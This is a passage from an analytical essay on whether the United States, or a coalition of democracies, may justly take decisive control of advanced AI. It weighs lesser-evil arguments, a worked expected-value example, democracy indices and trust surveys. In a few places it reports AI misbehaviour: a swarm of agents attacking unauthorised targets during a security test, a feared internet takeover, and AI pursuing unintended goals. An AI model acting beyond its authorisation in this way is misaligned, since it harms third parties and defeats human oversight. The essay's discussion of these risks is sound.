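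Lake's bargain works because weaker states can take back their compliance when the stronger one stops keeping its side, and they can do this only because no country has decisive control. A state with decisive control could stop supplying the benefits and still keep its power. Weaker states could not end the bargain, so their obedience would no longer be evidence that they thought it a good one.

Kindleberger did not conclude from his theory that the United States should lead forever. At the end of his 1973 book, he listed three hopeful futures: revived American leadership, European leadership, and international institutions with real authority over states. He thought the third was the most attractive and perhaps the least likely.

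## The argument that democratic control is the lesser evil

Other defenders of American control argue that some government will end up with decisive power over advanced AI, and that an elected one would be better than a dictatorship. They don't claim that the United States has earned that power. They can admit that foreigners would have no vote and would depend on Washington's goodwill, because they think foreigners would do worse under Beijing.

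### From Aschenbrenner to Amodei

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of this argument in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he used the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 soldiers, and at least 20,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, because AI would compress decades of military research into a few years. He also argues that a dictator with that lead could stay in power indefinitely, since robot soldiers and police would never rebel.

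In July 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar argument in the Washington Post. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, quotes him asking whether the United States and its allies would spread the benefits of AI or authoritarian governments would use it to expand their power. Altman wrote that "there is no third option."

Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the argument its current form in two essays. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he pointed out that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. AI could remove that limit by supplying drone armies, reading everyone's messages and identifying dissenters before they organize. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he added that AI will probably become the main source of military and economic power, and compared a country three years behind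 in AI to medieval swordsmen facing U.S. Marines. He concluded that democracies must stay ahead, and proposed that they form a coalition and deny advanced chips to their adversaries. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* criticized this as Cold War logic.

Amodei worries more about democracies than Altman did in his op-ed. When he ranked the actors who might use AI to seize power, he put the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies second, ahead of AI companies such as his own. He compared democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it.

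Altman and Amodei both run companies that would profit if Washington held back their Chinese rivals. That is a good reason to examine their premises closely, but it doesn't show that any of them is false.

### The argument in premises

As a defense of decisive control, the argument runs:

1. Someone will gain decisive control of advanced AI.
2. The only candidates are democracies, led by the United States, and autocracies, led by China.
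3. People in other countries would fare better under democratic control.
4. When every option is bad, one should choose the least bad.
5. So democracies should take decisive control before an autocracy does.

Elections matter to this argument only as evidence for premise 3, because they suggest how the winner would behave. If an unelected government were likely to treat outsiders better, the argument would favor that government. So even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that American voters can authorize their government to decide for anyone else.

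### Whether control will concentrate

Premise 1 would be false if several countries kept their AI roughly equal. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that Moonshot released in July, reached frontier-level performance, and anyone can download and modify its weights, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, argues that giving everyone powerful AI guards against control by a few companies and governments. If rivals keep catching up within months, no country may ever get far enough ahead to rule the others.

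Amodei replies that each generation of AI helps to build the next, so a small lead could turn into a huge one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that this process had begun to speed up AI development across the industry. Publishing a model's weights also spreads power less evenly than it seems. A student in Nairobi can download Kimi K3, but running millions of copies takes huge data centers, and most of the world's new computing power is in the United States.

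These replies show that decisive control is a serious possibility, but not that it is inevitable. A democracy that races for it might therefore succeed where nobody else would have, and so create the danger it was supposed to save people from.

A democracy also doesn't need decisive control to stop China from getting it, since a rough balance of power would be enough. Amodei worries that under such a balance the world could split into spheres, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each autocracy repressing its own people forever. He therefore wants democracies to be strong enough to contain autocracies and limit what they do at home. The second aim is much more ambitious than keeping China from conquering Kenya, because ending repression inside China requires power over China. It needs a separate argument for intervening in other countries.

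### Whether restraint is a third option

On April 29, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont held a public discussion at the U.S. Capitol of advanced AI as a danger to both the United States and China. According to Pekingnology, the speakers included Max Tegmark of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The researchers in China joined online (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*, 2026). Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance described the event as a joint warning and a call for stronger international cooperation (*US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

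Sanders then made specific proposals. Before Donald Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping in May, Sanders urged them in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* to let scientists agree on "redlines" for dangerous AI behavior and to work toward a treaty banning superintelligence. In September he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

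The administration started from the opposite view. Responsible Statecraft quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Yet by September Bessent was negotiating with Chinese officials over a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to the channel and a regular dialogue. In November Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

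This is weak evidence that the two countries could agree to limit AI development. None of these agreements stops anyone from building a more powerful model. The scientists at the Capitol were already worried about AI and didn't negotiate for their governments. It is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the new channel, and neither government has explained how the military agreement will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

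Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful." He argues that any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good. Each side would therefore be tempted to break the treaty and would expect the other to break it too.

The best answer is that a treaty could limit things inspectors can see. An opinion piece in Common Dreams points out that the most powerful models need enormous data centers, a lot of electricity and chips from a few suppliers. These would be harder to hide than software. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the U.S.-China dialogue to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. But inspections could expose secrets, and they would become less reliable if developers learned to train powerful models with far fewer chips.

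Amodei has moved some way toward this answer. In January he called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable," because authoritarian countries would continue. In September he proposed slowing down in three steps, in the last of which democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Altman agreed that month that development needed to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). By December Amodei supported a pause if it was verifiable and included China, as Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. He still doubted that such an agreement would last and preferred measures such as national regulation and limits on chip exports, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026).

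Two of the best-known people who made the argument no longer treat restraint as hopeless. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how likely an agreement is to work and how bad it would be to try and fail.

### Whether outsiders would fare better

Amodei worries about China mainly because its government is autocratic and runs a high-tech surveillance state, which it has used against the Uyghurs. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that how a government treats its own people doesn't show that it threatens anyone else. This is a fair objection to predictions about which countries China will attack, but it is weaker once a government has decisive control. People everywhere are then under its power, and how it treated its own people is the best guide available to how it will treat them.

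Aschenbrenner gives a better reason to prefer democracies. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants a system in which people can experiment, compete and correct mistakes. A dictator who locked in his own ideas would make that impossible. But elections mostly correct the mistakes that voters notice and care about, and people in other countries, such as Kenyans, can't vote in them. Separately, democracies have a mixed record in how they treat foreigners.

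The country that won might also stop being a democracy. A president who wants to rule by force today needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, but one with an AI-controlled army might need only a handful. Amodei warns that AI tools could get around the safeguards that keep a democracy's army from turning on its own people, and that some democracies are already letting those safeguards erode. Aschenbrenner thinks that anyone with superintelligence would find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition. Premise 3 is therefore easy to overrate if one compares the United States and China as they are now instead of considering how each would behave after gaining more power than any government has ever had.

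Democratic control is still probably the lesser evil. An American government would start with courts, rival parties and a free press, and it would need time to get rid of them. But its advantage over an autocracy would be smaller for outsiders than for Americans, and less certain to last.

Hardly anyone rejects premise 4 in the abstract, but applying it here is difficult because, unlike most voters choosing the less bad of two politicians, the United States would be one of the options. It would be declaring itself the lesser evil on behalf of people in other countries, such as Indonesians and Kenyans, who might agree but have not been asked. China's government could make the same argument for itself.

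### When to race and when to seek agreement

Racing can also cause a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner admits that in a tight race both sides would abandon caution, and that a lead of two years instead of two months could be decisive for safety. Amodei's plan in January was to keep chips from China so that democracies would have a few years' lead in which to build AI carefully.

The events of 2026 make that plan look less reliable. During a security test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. The United States had been ahead the whole time, but American companies had not slowed down enough to satisfy him.

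An invented example shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose that, for people outside the United States and China, democratic control is worth 70, authoritarian control 20, shared control 80 and a catastrophe 0. A race carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If the world avoids one, the democracies have a 70 percent chance of winning. The expected value of racing is then:

0.8 × (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 20) = 44

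Seeking an agreement is worth 80 if it succeeds. If it fails, the race goes ahead anyway, but the democracies have lost time and have only a 50 percent chance of winning:

0.8 × (0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 20) = 36

Seeking agreement and failing therefore scores 8 points lower than racing from the start, while succeeding scores 36 points higher. If *p* is the chance of success, seeking agreement is better when 80*p* + 36(1 − *p*) > 44, or when *p* is above about 18 percent.

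In this example democratic control is far better than authoritarian control, as premise 3 says. A person can accept that premise and still think democracies should first try for an agreement, even one that will probably fail.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Value of racing | Value if talks fail | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 36 | 18% |
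| Authoritarian control is worth 0 | 39.2 | 28 | 22% |
| A race carries no risk of catastrophe | 55 | 45 | 29% |
| A race carries a 50% risk of catastrophe | 27.5 | 22.5 | 9% |
| Failed talks cut the democracies' chance to 30% | 44 | 28 | 31% |
| Failed talks make the race tighter and double the risk of catastrophe | 44 | 27 | 32% |
| Shared control is worth only 50 | 44 | 36 | 57% |

The required chance of success depends only modestly on how bad Chinese control would be, although much of the public argument is about that. Lowering the value of Chinese control from 20 to 0 raises the required chance from 18 to 22 percent. A value of −100, which makes Chinese control far worse than a catastrophe, raises it to about 30 percent.

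The value of shared control matters much more. If it is below 44, seeking an agreement is not justified, however likely the attempt is to succeed. Someone who expects a shared arrangement to leave more than a billion people under permanent repression, or to collapse into war, might well put the value that low. Sanders would presumably put it much higher, because he thinks a treaty could prevent superintelligence altogether.

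The other big disagreement is about how much a failed attempt would hurt democracies. Aschenbrenner expects it to leave them no time for caution, which is the situation in the next-to-last row. But countries can negotiate while they compete. In November the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies around the time it was reaching an agreement with Xi. If failed talks cut the democracies' chance of winning only from 70 to 65 percent, a 6 percent chance of success would be enough to justify the attempt.

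Doubts about democracies also strengthen the case for seeking agreement. If a victorious democracy has a one-in-four chance of turning into a dictatorship worth 20, democratic control is worth 57.5 on average, and the chance of success needed to justify seeking agreement falls from 18 to about 12 percent.

Nobody can measure these numbers, and Aschenbrenner could reasonably put the chance of a lasting agreement at only 5 percent. With the original figures, he would then be right to prefer racing. But he would be relying on an estimate about diplomacy, which evidence about the evils of dictatorship could not replace.

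### What a lesser evil permits

Suppose the argument is sound and a democracy must take control to keep out something worse. Britain made a similar claim about Iceland in 1940. Germany had just invaded Denmark and Norway, and Britain feared that Iceland would be next. Iceland was neutral and had declined an offer of British protection, but on May 10 British marines landed in Reykjavik. Iceland's government protested against the violation of its neutrality and asked people to treat the soldiers as guests. Britain promised to pay compensation, stay out of Iceland's internal affairs and leave when the war ended.

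If Britain was right about the danger, the landing may well have been permissible. But it gave the British Parliament no right to tax Icelanders or write their laws, and Britain didn't claim one. Icelanders had good reason not to sabotage the British defenses because doing so would have helped Germany, not because Britain had any authority over them. Similarly, a democracy that took control of AI to keep a dictatorship from getting it first would be justified in holding that power. Kenyans might have reason not to help a hostile government steal the democracy's models, but they would have no general duty to obey the democracy's decisions about AI.

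Britain's promise of compensation also matters, because a government that chooses the lesser evil still harms people who had no part in the choice, and it owes them more than a justification. If a democracy stopped Indonesia from training its own large models, for example, it might owe Indonesians access to comparable models and compensation for the industry they could not build. It would also have to take no more control than the danger required.

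Finally, the justification lasts only as long as there is no better option. American troops took over from the British in Iceland in 1941. After the war the United States asked for long-term bases, but Iceland refused, and the last of the wartime troops left in 1947. Iceland let American forces return in 1951 under a defense agreement. Iceland had fewer than 150,000 people and no army, yet it could refuse because the United States was not prepared to force it. A government with decisive control of AI could ignore a refusal much more easily, and it would have an incentive to conclude that the danger had not passed.

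Even before anyone has won the AI race, a government that says it must take control because no agreement is possible needs to have seriously tried to reach one. Otherwise, it can't know that its control is the least bad option available.

Winning would also remove the main reason for holding control, which is to prevent authoritarian control, worth 20 in the example. Once no autocracy could take over, the democracies would be choosing between keeping control, worth 70, and sharing it, worth 80. Under premise 4, they should then share it.

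## How democracies treat foreigners and how far foreigners trust them

The lesser-evil argument depends on how a democracy would treat people who can't vote in its elections. No state has had decisive control of AI, so the best evidence is how democracies have used other kinds of power over foreigners.

### Peace between democracies

Democracies hardly ever go to war with each other. The political scientist Michael Doyle drew attention to this in 1983, and in 1988 fellow political scientist Jack Levy called it "as close as anything we have to an empirical law" of international relations. Researchers usually count a conflict as a war only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths, and the possible exceptions are borderline cases, such as the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999.

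Some scholars doubt that democracy explains why democracies have rarely fought each other. Few democracies existed before 1945, and most of the later ones were on the same side in the Cold War, so a common enemy may have kept them at peace. But the peace has largely held in the 35 years since the Cold War ended, which makes that explanation less convincing.

The finding covers only wars between two democracies. Many studies find that democracies fight about as often as other states, mostly against non-democracies. Doyle himself thought that liberal states had often been reckless toward weak non-liberal ones. Britain and France were among the more democratic countries of their day when they conquered much of Africa. The finding also leaves out secret operations, such as those the United States used against the elected governments of Guatemala and Chile.

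Most people live outside the countries that the finding covers. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 74% of the world's population lives in autocracies. That figure includes India, Indonesia and Pakistan, which all hold elections, so a broader definition of democracy would give a lower one.

It is also unclear whether the peace would survive decisive control of AI. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who have to fight and pay for a war will hesitate to start one. Voters would have less reason to hesitate if drones did the fighting. And a country too weak to resist might give in without a battle, in which case its surrender would not appear in the statistics on war.

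### Where legal protections stop

American surveillance law treats people very differently depending on their nationality and location. The FBI generally needs a warrant to read the emails of someone in Chicago. Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, lets intelligence agencies make American companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant. A special court approves the general procedures each year but not each target. Targets need not be suspected criminals, because the agencies may collect information relevant to American foreign policy as well as to terrorism. The government reported about 292,000 targets in 2024.

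Congress's debates about Section 702 are mostly about Americans whose messages the agencies collect because they wrote to a foreign target. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted on whether to require a warrant for officials to search the collected messages for an American's. The proposal failed on a 212 to 212 tie, and it would not have protected foreigners. A Kenyan lawyer who discusses a case with an American chatbot may well leave a record that the agencies could demand.

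Europeans have won some protection from American surveillance. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, partly because Europeans had no adequate way to challenge that surveillance. American companies needed the data, so in 2022 President Joe Biden ordered that surveillance be necessary and proportionate, whatever the target's nationality. He also created a review court for complaints, but only people from approved places, chiefly the EU and Britain, can use it. Kenya had no comparable leverage, and Kenyans can't complain to the court.

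A democracy can protect the rights of people outside its borders. In 2020 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the country's foreign intelligence service must respect the privacy rights of foreigners abroad. Foreign journalists who could not vote in Germany had helped bring the case.

Some proposals for governing AI protect Americans more than foreigners, as Section 702 does. In June 2026 Amodei called for a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. He thinks democracies may need such weapons against foreign enemies and gives Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example, but he sees "no justification for their use against Americans." Wherever the weapons are used, he wants them to respond to court orders and legislation, and he suggests that judges or a legal panel could control an off switch.

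In *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University in China criticize the ban. They argue that the dangers of autonomous weapons cross borders, so a framework aimed at human safety would apply the ban everywhere. They suspect that Amodei drew the line at the border to repair his company's relations with the Trump administration.

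The suspicion is speculative, and the two cases differ in an ordinary way. Soldiers may shoot at an invading army, but no government may treat its own people like that. A worldwide ban that Russia ignored could also leave Ukraine worse off.

But this reason holds only if foreigners are either enemies in a war or people the government leaves alone. Under decisive control, many would be neither. If the United States enforced limits on AI in Kenya, Kenyans would be under its power much as Americans are, and would need the same protection from its weapons. A better rule would forbid using fully autonomous weapons to police civilians anywhere.

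Amodei's January essay made a similar distinction. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he ruled out AI-powered mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a democracy's own people but considered both legitimate against autocratic adversaries. He wants to weaken those governments, but the propaganda would also reach their citizens, who have no vote in either country.

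### What crosses the border anyway

Some democratic institutions designed for citizens have also helped foreigners. In 2013 the Guardian and the Washington Post revealed how the US government was using Section 702, drawing on documents leaked by the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden. The next year President Barack Obama ordered intelligence agencies to give foreigners some privacy safeguards.

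Courts have occasionally helped foreigners too. In 2008 the Supreme Court allowed foreigners held at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba to challenge their detention, largely because the United States has complete practical control of the base. The same reasoning could support letting foreigners challenge American decisions about AI in American courts if the United States gained decisive control of the technology. But the Court is unlikely to agree, given its 2020 ruling on foreigners abroad.

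A change of government can help or harm foreigners, who have no vote in it. Two days after taking office in 2009, Obama banned the brutal interrogation methods that the CIA had used on foreign prisoners. George W. Bush started a program against HIV in 2003 that the American government credits with saving about 25 million lives, mostly in Africa. In 2025 the Trump administration suddenly cut foreign aid, and clinics in several African countries closed.

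Autocracies do worse by most of these measures. In 2018 Le Monde reported that computers in the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters in Ethiopia had sent their data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied it. China has no independent newspapers to investigate the claim, and its voters can't replace the government. A Kenyan who suspected that Chinese intelligence had read her messages would have no independent Chinese court to turn to.

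China looks better than the United States if one counts wars. It has not fought a major one since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, while the United States has fought in Iraq and Afghanistan and, this year, against Iran. But the United States has been much more powerful for most of that time, so the difference may be due more to China's having had fewer opportunities than to its restraint. People also know more about American abuses because American journalists can publish them, so comparing known abuses tends to make democracies look worse than they are.

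### Whether a democracy stays one

These institutions would benefit foreigners only as long as they lasted. V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, tries to measure how democratic each country is. It asks experts on each country to rate things such as press censorship and how far the legislature investigates the executive. Five or more experts typically rate each item, and the project combines their ratings into scores from 0 to 1. Its Electoral Democracy Index covers elections and the freedoms they depend on. Its Liberal Democracy Index adds checks on the executive, the rule of law and civil liberties.

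| United States | 2024 | 2025 | Rank in 2025, of 179 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democracy Index | 0.75 | 0.57 | 51st |
| Electoral Democracy Index | 0.84 | 0.74 | 46th |

The 0.18 fall on the liberal index was about three times the next largest that year. In more than 25,000 yearly country scores since 1789, V-Dem records only 36 larger drops. The biggest was in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded. The experts saw most of the decline in checks on the president, the rule of law and freedom of expression. V-Dem's uncertainty range for the 2025 score is 0.51 to 0.62, so disagreement among the experts is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

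Other organizations found a much smaller decline. According to a Pew Research Center comparison, Freedom House lowered its rating of the United States from 84 to 81 out of 100, and the Economist Intelligence Unit lowered its rating from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10. Those are drops of 3% and 2% of their scales, compared with 18% for V-Dem. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have also warned that experts may be becoming more pessimistic than the facts justify. When they checked more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, they found little worldwide decline.

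V-Dem rates elections only in years when a country holds national ones, so its 2025 score for the United States still used ratings of the 2024 election. V-Dem reported that its former director, Staffan Lindberg, called the 2026 midterms "a critical test." Democrats then won control of Congress, Chow reported. Their win is good evidence that American voters can still remove people from power.

Nord and colleagues count 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 becoming more democratic. They find that the level of democracy the average person lives under has fallen back to where it was in 1978, while the average country's has fallen only to its 1995 level, because some very populous countries have become less democratic. V-Dem's steering committee adds that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015.

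These figures show that even an old democracy can change quickly, though not that American democracy is about to end. This matters a great deal for control that is supposed to last. If a democracy has a 1% chance each year of turning into a dictatorship, the chance that it does so is about 5% within five years and about 39% within fifty. Even at half a percent a year, the chance within fifty years is about 22%. Nobody knows the true rate, but a foreigner could reasonably accept a democracy's control for a few years and still reject permanent control.

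Democracies can also recover. V-Dem lists Brazil and Poland among the countries becoming more democratic, and the United States had scores similar to today's in the 1960s and 1970s before it improved. But a country can recover only if the government's opponents can still defeat it, and advanced AI could make the government harder to defeat.

### People who can refuse orders

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Members climbed the fence to get inside, and within hours 190 of them voted to end martial law. Some officers held back from carrying out orders against the assembly. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited the vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who did their duties half-heartedly.

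Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, told Gultasli in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* that AI could remove this check, as Amodei also fears. AI systems built to obey completely could replace both soldiers and civil servants. Davidson thinks either a president or the head of a company could gain such power.

Outsiders might not notice in time if a few people gained very capable AI systems. Davidson points out that a company can improve its software without building new data centers, so the public and most of the government could know nothing about it. He puts the chance of an "intelligence explosion," in which AI rapidly improves itself, at about 50% within five years, but says it is not certain that progress would continue that way.

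To remedy this, he proposes that AI systems that replace officials must not obey every instruction. He also thinks AI could strengthen democracy, for instance by telling citizens what their government is doing and helping officials learn what citizens want. But whoever decides which orders a system should refuse would have a lot of power. Amodei's proposal that military systems answer to courts and legislatures partly solves this problem because it leaves the decision with public institutions.

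An AI system that refused only illegal orders would do less for foreigners than for citizens, because it would still carry out legal orders that harmed people abroad. Soldiers have sometimes protected foreigners when the institutions above them did not. In March 1968, while American soldiers were killing hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and some of the survivors. He told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked, and he got the villagers out. An AI system could do the same only if it recognized foreigners' rights.

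### What people abroad say

In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. It surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States and 3,605 in the United States (Pew Research Center, *How People Around the World View AI*). The median across countries was 55% for trust in one's own country (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, 2025). The medians were 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China (Pew Research Center, *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, 2025).

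Trust varied widely around the medians. At least six in ten people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States, but most Europeans did not. Only 7% of Japanese trusted China, while Kenyans were more likely to trust it than not.

Newer results look better for China, though they come from different places. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents a Pew survey of 37 countries from this year. In seven middle-income countries where people answered the question about trust, a median of 43% trusted China, 35% the United States and 34% the EU, according to *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026). China led in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and the Palestinian territories that Pew surveyed. None of these was in the 2025 survey, so the figures don't show that trust in China rose from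 27% to 43%. China still trailed on trust in a June poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries, according to *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026).

General opinion of the United States has worsened, however. A separate Pew poll this spring found that people viewed China more favorably than the United States in 25 of 36 countries and territories, according to WRVO (2026). That total depends partly on which countries were polled. People in India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea, all in China's region, still preferred the United States, according to Asia Times. Across 17 middle-income countries and territories, a median of 75% said that the United States interferes in other countries' affairs, while 45% said the same of China.

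People's opinion of a country strongly affects their trust in its AI policy. In Turkey in 2025, 57% of people who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, but only 12% of those who disliked it did. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) found that people who favor international cooperation trust more governments, including their own country's rivals. Many survey answers are therefore probably not judgments of a government's record on AI, which few people have had a chance to study.

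These results count against the claim that the world already trusts the United States to look after AI. Even where people do trust a government, their trust doesn't give it a right to rule them. A parent can trust a neighbor to watch the children for an evening without giving him custody. Many Kenyans trusted both the American and Chinese governments, but that can't have given both of them authority over Kenya.

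Pew asked people whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively, and they could say yes to more than one. It didn't ask whether they would let a foreign government overrule their own. In India, where 89% trusted their own country to regulate AI, most people would probably object to that. In Greece, where only 22% trusted theirs, some might welcome it, but they would still need a way to withdraw their consent if they changed their minds.

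## Whether a coalition of democracies has a better claim

People abroad have at least two reasons to be wary of one democracy that controls AI. It might stop being a democracy, and even if it doesn't, it answers only to its own voters. Sharing control among several democracies would help with both problems, because the members could restrain one another and more people would have elected someone who helps make the decisions.

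But a coalition gets its authority from its members, so it can't have more than they give it. If Americans can't authorize a government to decide for Kenyans, and neither can Germans or Japanese, it is hard to see how the three could do so together. If ten neighbors agree to turn their music down at night, their agreement doesn't bind the family across the street, and it still wouldn't if an eleventh neighbor joined.

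Even a large coalition doesn't speak for the world as a majority of voters speaks for a country. A majority binds a minority only if both belong to a group that is entitled to decide together, and a coalition's members choose each other. Their citizens would probably not be a majority of humanity anyway. The nine founding members Forethought suggests for a joint AI project (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea) have about 760 million people, or 9% of the world's population. By V-Dem's count, about a quarter of the world's population lives in democracies.

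### Amodei's coalition

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that democracies freely share chips and chipmaking machines and jointly keep both from their adversaries. They would coordinate safety rules so that companies would not face incompatible tests in each country. They would defend each other against attacks that use AI, help one another through job losses, and harmonize approval of new drugs. Every member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home.

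The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit other countries that met its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, and he would encourage this by making membership more attractive and staying out less so. In an earlier version of the proposal, which *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes, he called military superiority "the stick" and a share of AI's benefits "the carrot."

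The coalition's claim to authority is fairly modest. Each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs," and the coalition would not claim to govern outsiders. It would deny them chips, but if one state may keep dangerous technology from others, so may several acting together.

A coalition can gain power over outsiders without gaining any authority over them. Its refusal to supply AI could be much worse for them than a refusal by one country. If the United States alone cuts off a hospital in Nairobi, the hospital can look for a European or Korean supplier. If the suppliers' governments decide together, the hospital loses all of those suppliers at once and may have only Chinese models left.

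### Why the first AGI project might govern the world

Amodei describes cooperation between governments that keep their own AI industries. In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought considers a single joint project to build AGI, which might end up governing the world. The argument has three steps:

1. The builders have to decide what the AGI should do when its rules are unclear or need changing. The obvious choice is to give the project's own board the final say, so the board controls the AGI and the systems that the project builds later.
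2. If AGI leads quickly enough to superintelligence, the project gains decisive control before anyone can stop it.
3. The project then determines what happens to everyone else. It could give power back, for instance by publishing the model, but only if it chose to.

A private company is less likely to get that far, because its government can watch it and take it over. A project run by one government would still face foreign threats. A group of governments would be harder to stop, because it would have more military power and could include the countries the chip supply depends on.

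A coalition is worse for outsiders if its members could otherwise have resisted the United States. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that no advanced chip factory can do without, so the Netherlands is one of the few countries that could credibly refuse an American demand about AI. If the Netherlands joined the coalition, a country outside it, such as Kenya, would lose a possible counterweight to Washington.

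Forethought nevertheless weakly favors a project that several democracies govern together. It wants the arrangement to be temporary and the members to have fixed, weighted votes. It also wants outsiders to receive large benefits and credible promises that the project will respect their sovereignty. Otherwise, frightened countries might steal the model, skip safety tests to catch up, or bomb data centers.

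The votes would be weighted because, with one vote per country, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The weights would be fixed because AGI might let populations grow extremely fast, perhaps through digital people or artificial wombs, and a country could then increase its population to gain votes. Forethought admits that fixed weights could become very unfair as populations changed.

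It claims only that the chance of a de facto world government makes these features more desirable than they would otherwise be, not that they are best all things considered. Putting governments in charge, for example, could have serious drawbacks, because governments face fewer checks than companies and might be worse at preventing an AI from pursuing goals its makers didn't intend.

### How well members would restrain each other

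Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a footnoted version of the same note, gives a very simple model of the benefit of sharing control. If there is a 20% chance that a democracy's leader would try to make the project autocratic, the risk is 20% with one leader in charge, but 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, if four leaders would have to conspire.

The model assumes that each leader's intentions are independent of the others'. But a war or a depression can turn several countries toward autocracy at once, as happened in the 1930s. Suppose one period in ten is that bad and raises each leader's chance to 60%, while in other periods the chance is about 15.6%, so that the average is still 20%. The chance that all four want autocracy is then:

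0.1 × 0.6⁴ + 0.9 × 0.156⁴ ≈ 1.3%

That is about eight times Forethought's figure but still far below 20%. So sharing control makes autocracy much less likely, if four leaders really would have to agree.

Whether the members of a coalition could restrain one another depends on its voting rules. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project in which the United States would hold 52% of the voting shares and the eight other founders would hold 15% between them. The project would reserve 10% for countries that agree not to train their own frontier models and sell the rest to later members. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, even under a bad president. Major decisions, such as which principles the AI follows and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the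 founders. The United States would need the support of at least five other founders for those, but the other members could never overrule it.

Physical safeguards might matter more than votes, because a government that wanted to take over could ignore the votes. Half the project's data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted model, and unlocking it would require two-thirds of those countries. Forethought isn't sure this encryption is technically feasible, but if it worked, it would limit the US government's power.

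Americans make up about 45% of the founding countries' population but would hold 78% of the founders' shares, so each American would count for about four times as much as the average citizen of the other eight countries. Forethought concedes that the choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population," but its defense is that the United States might otherwise build AGI alone. This is a lesser-evil argument, so at most it justifies the project in holding power.

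### Whether including everyone would add much

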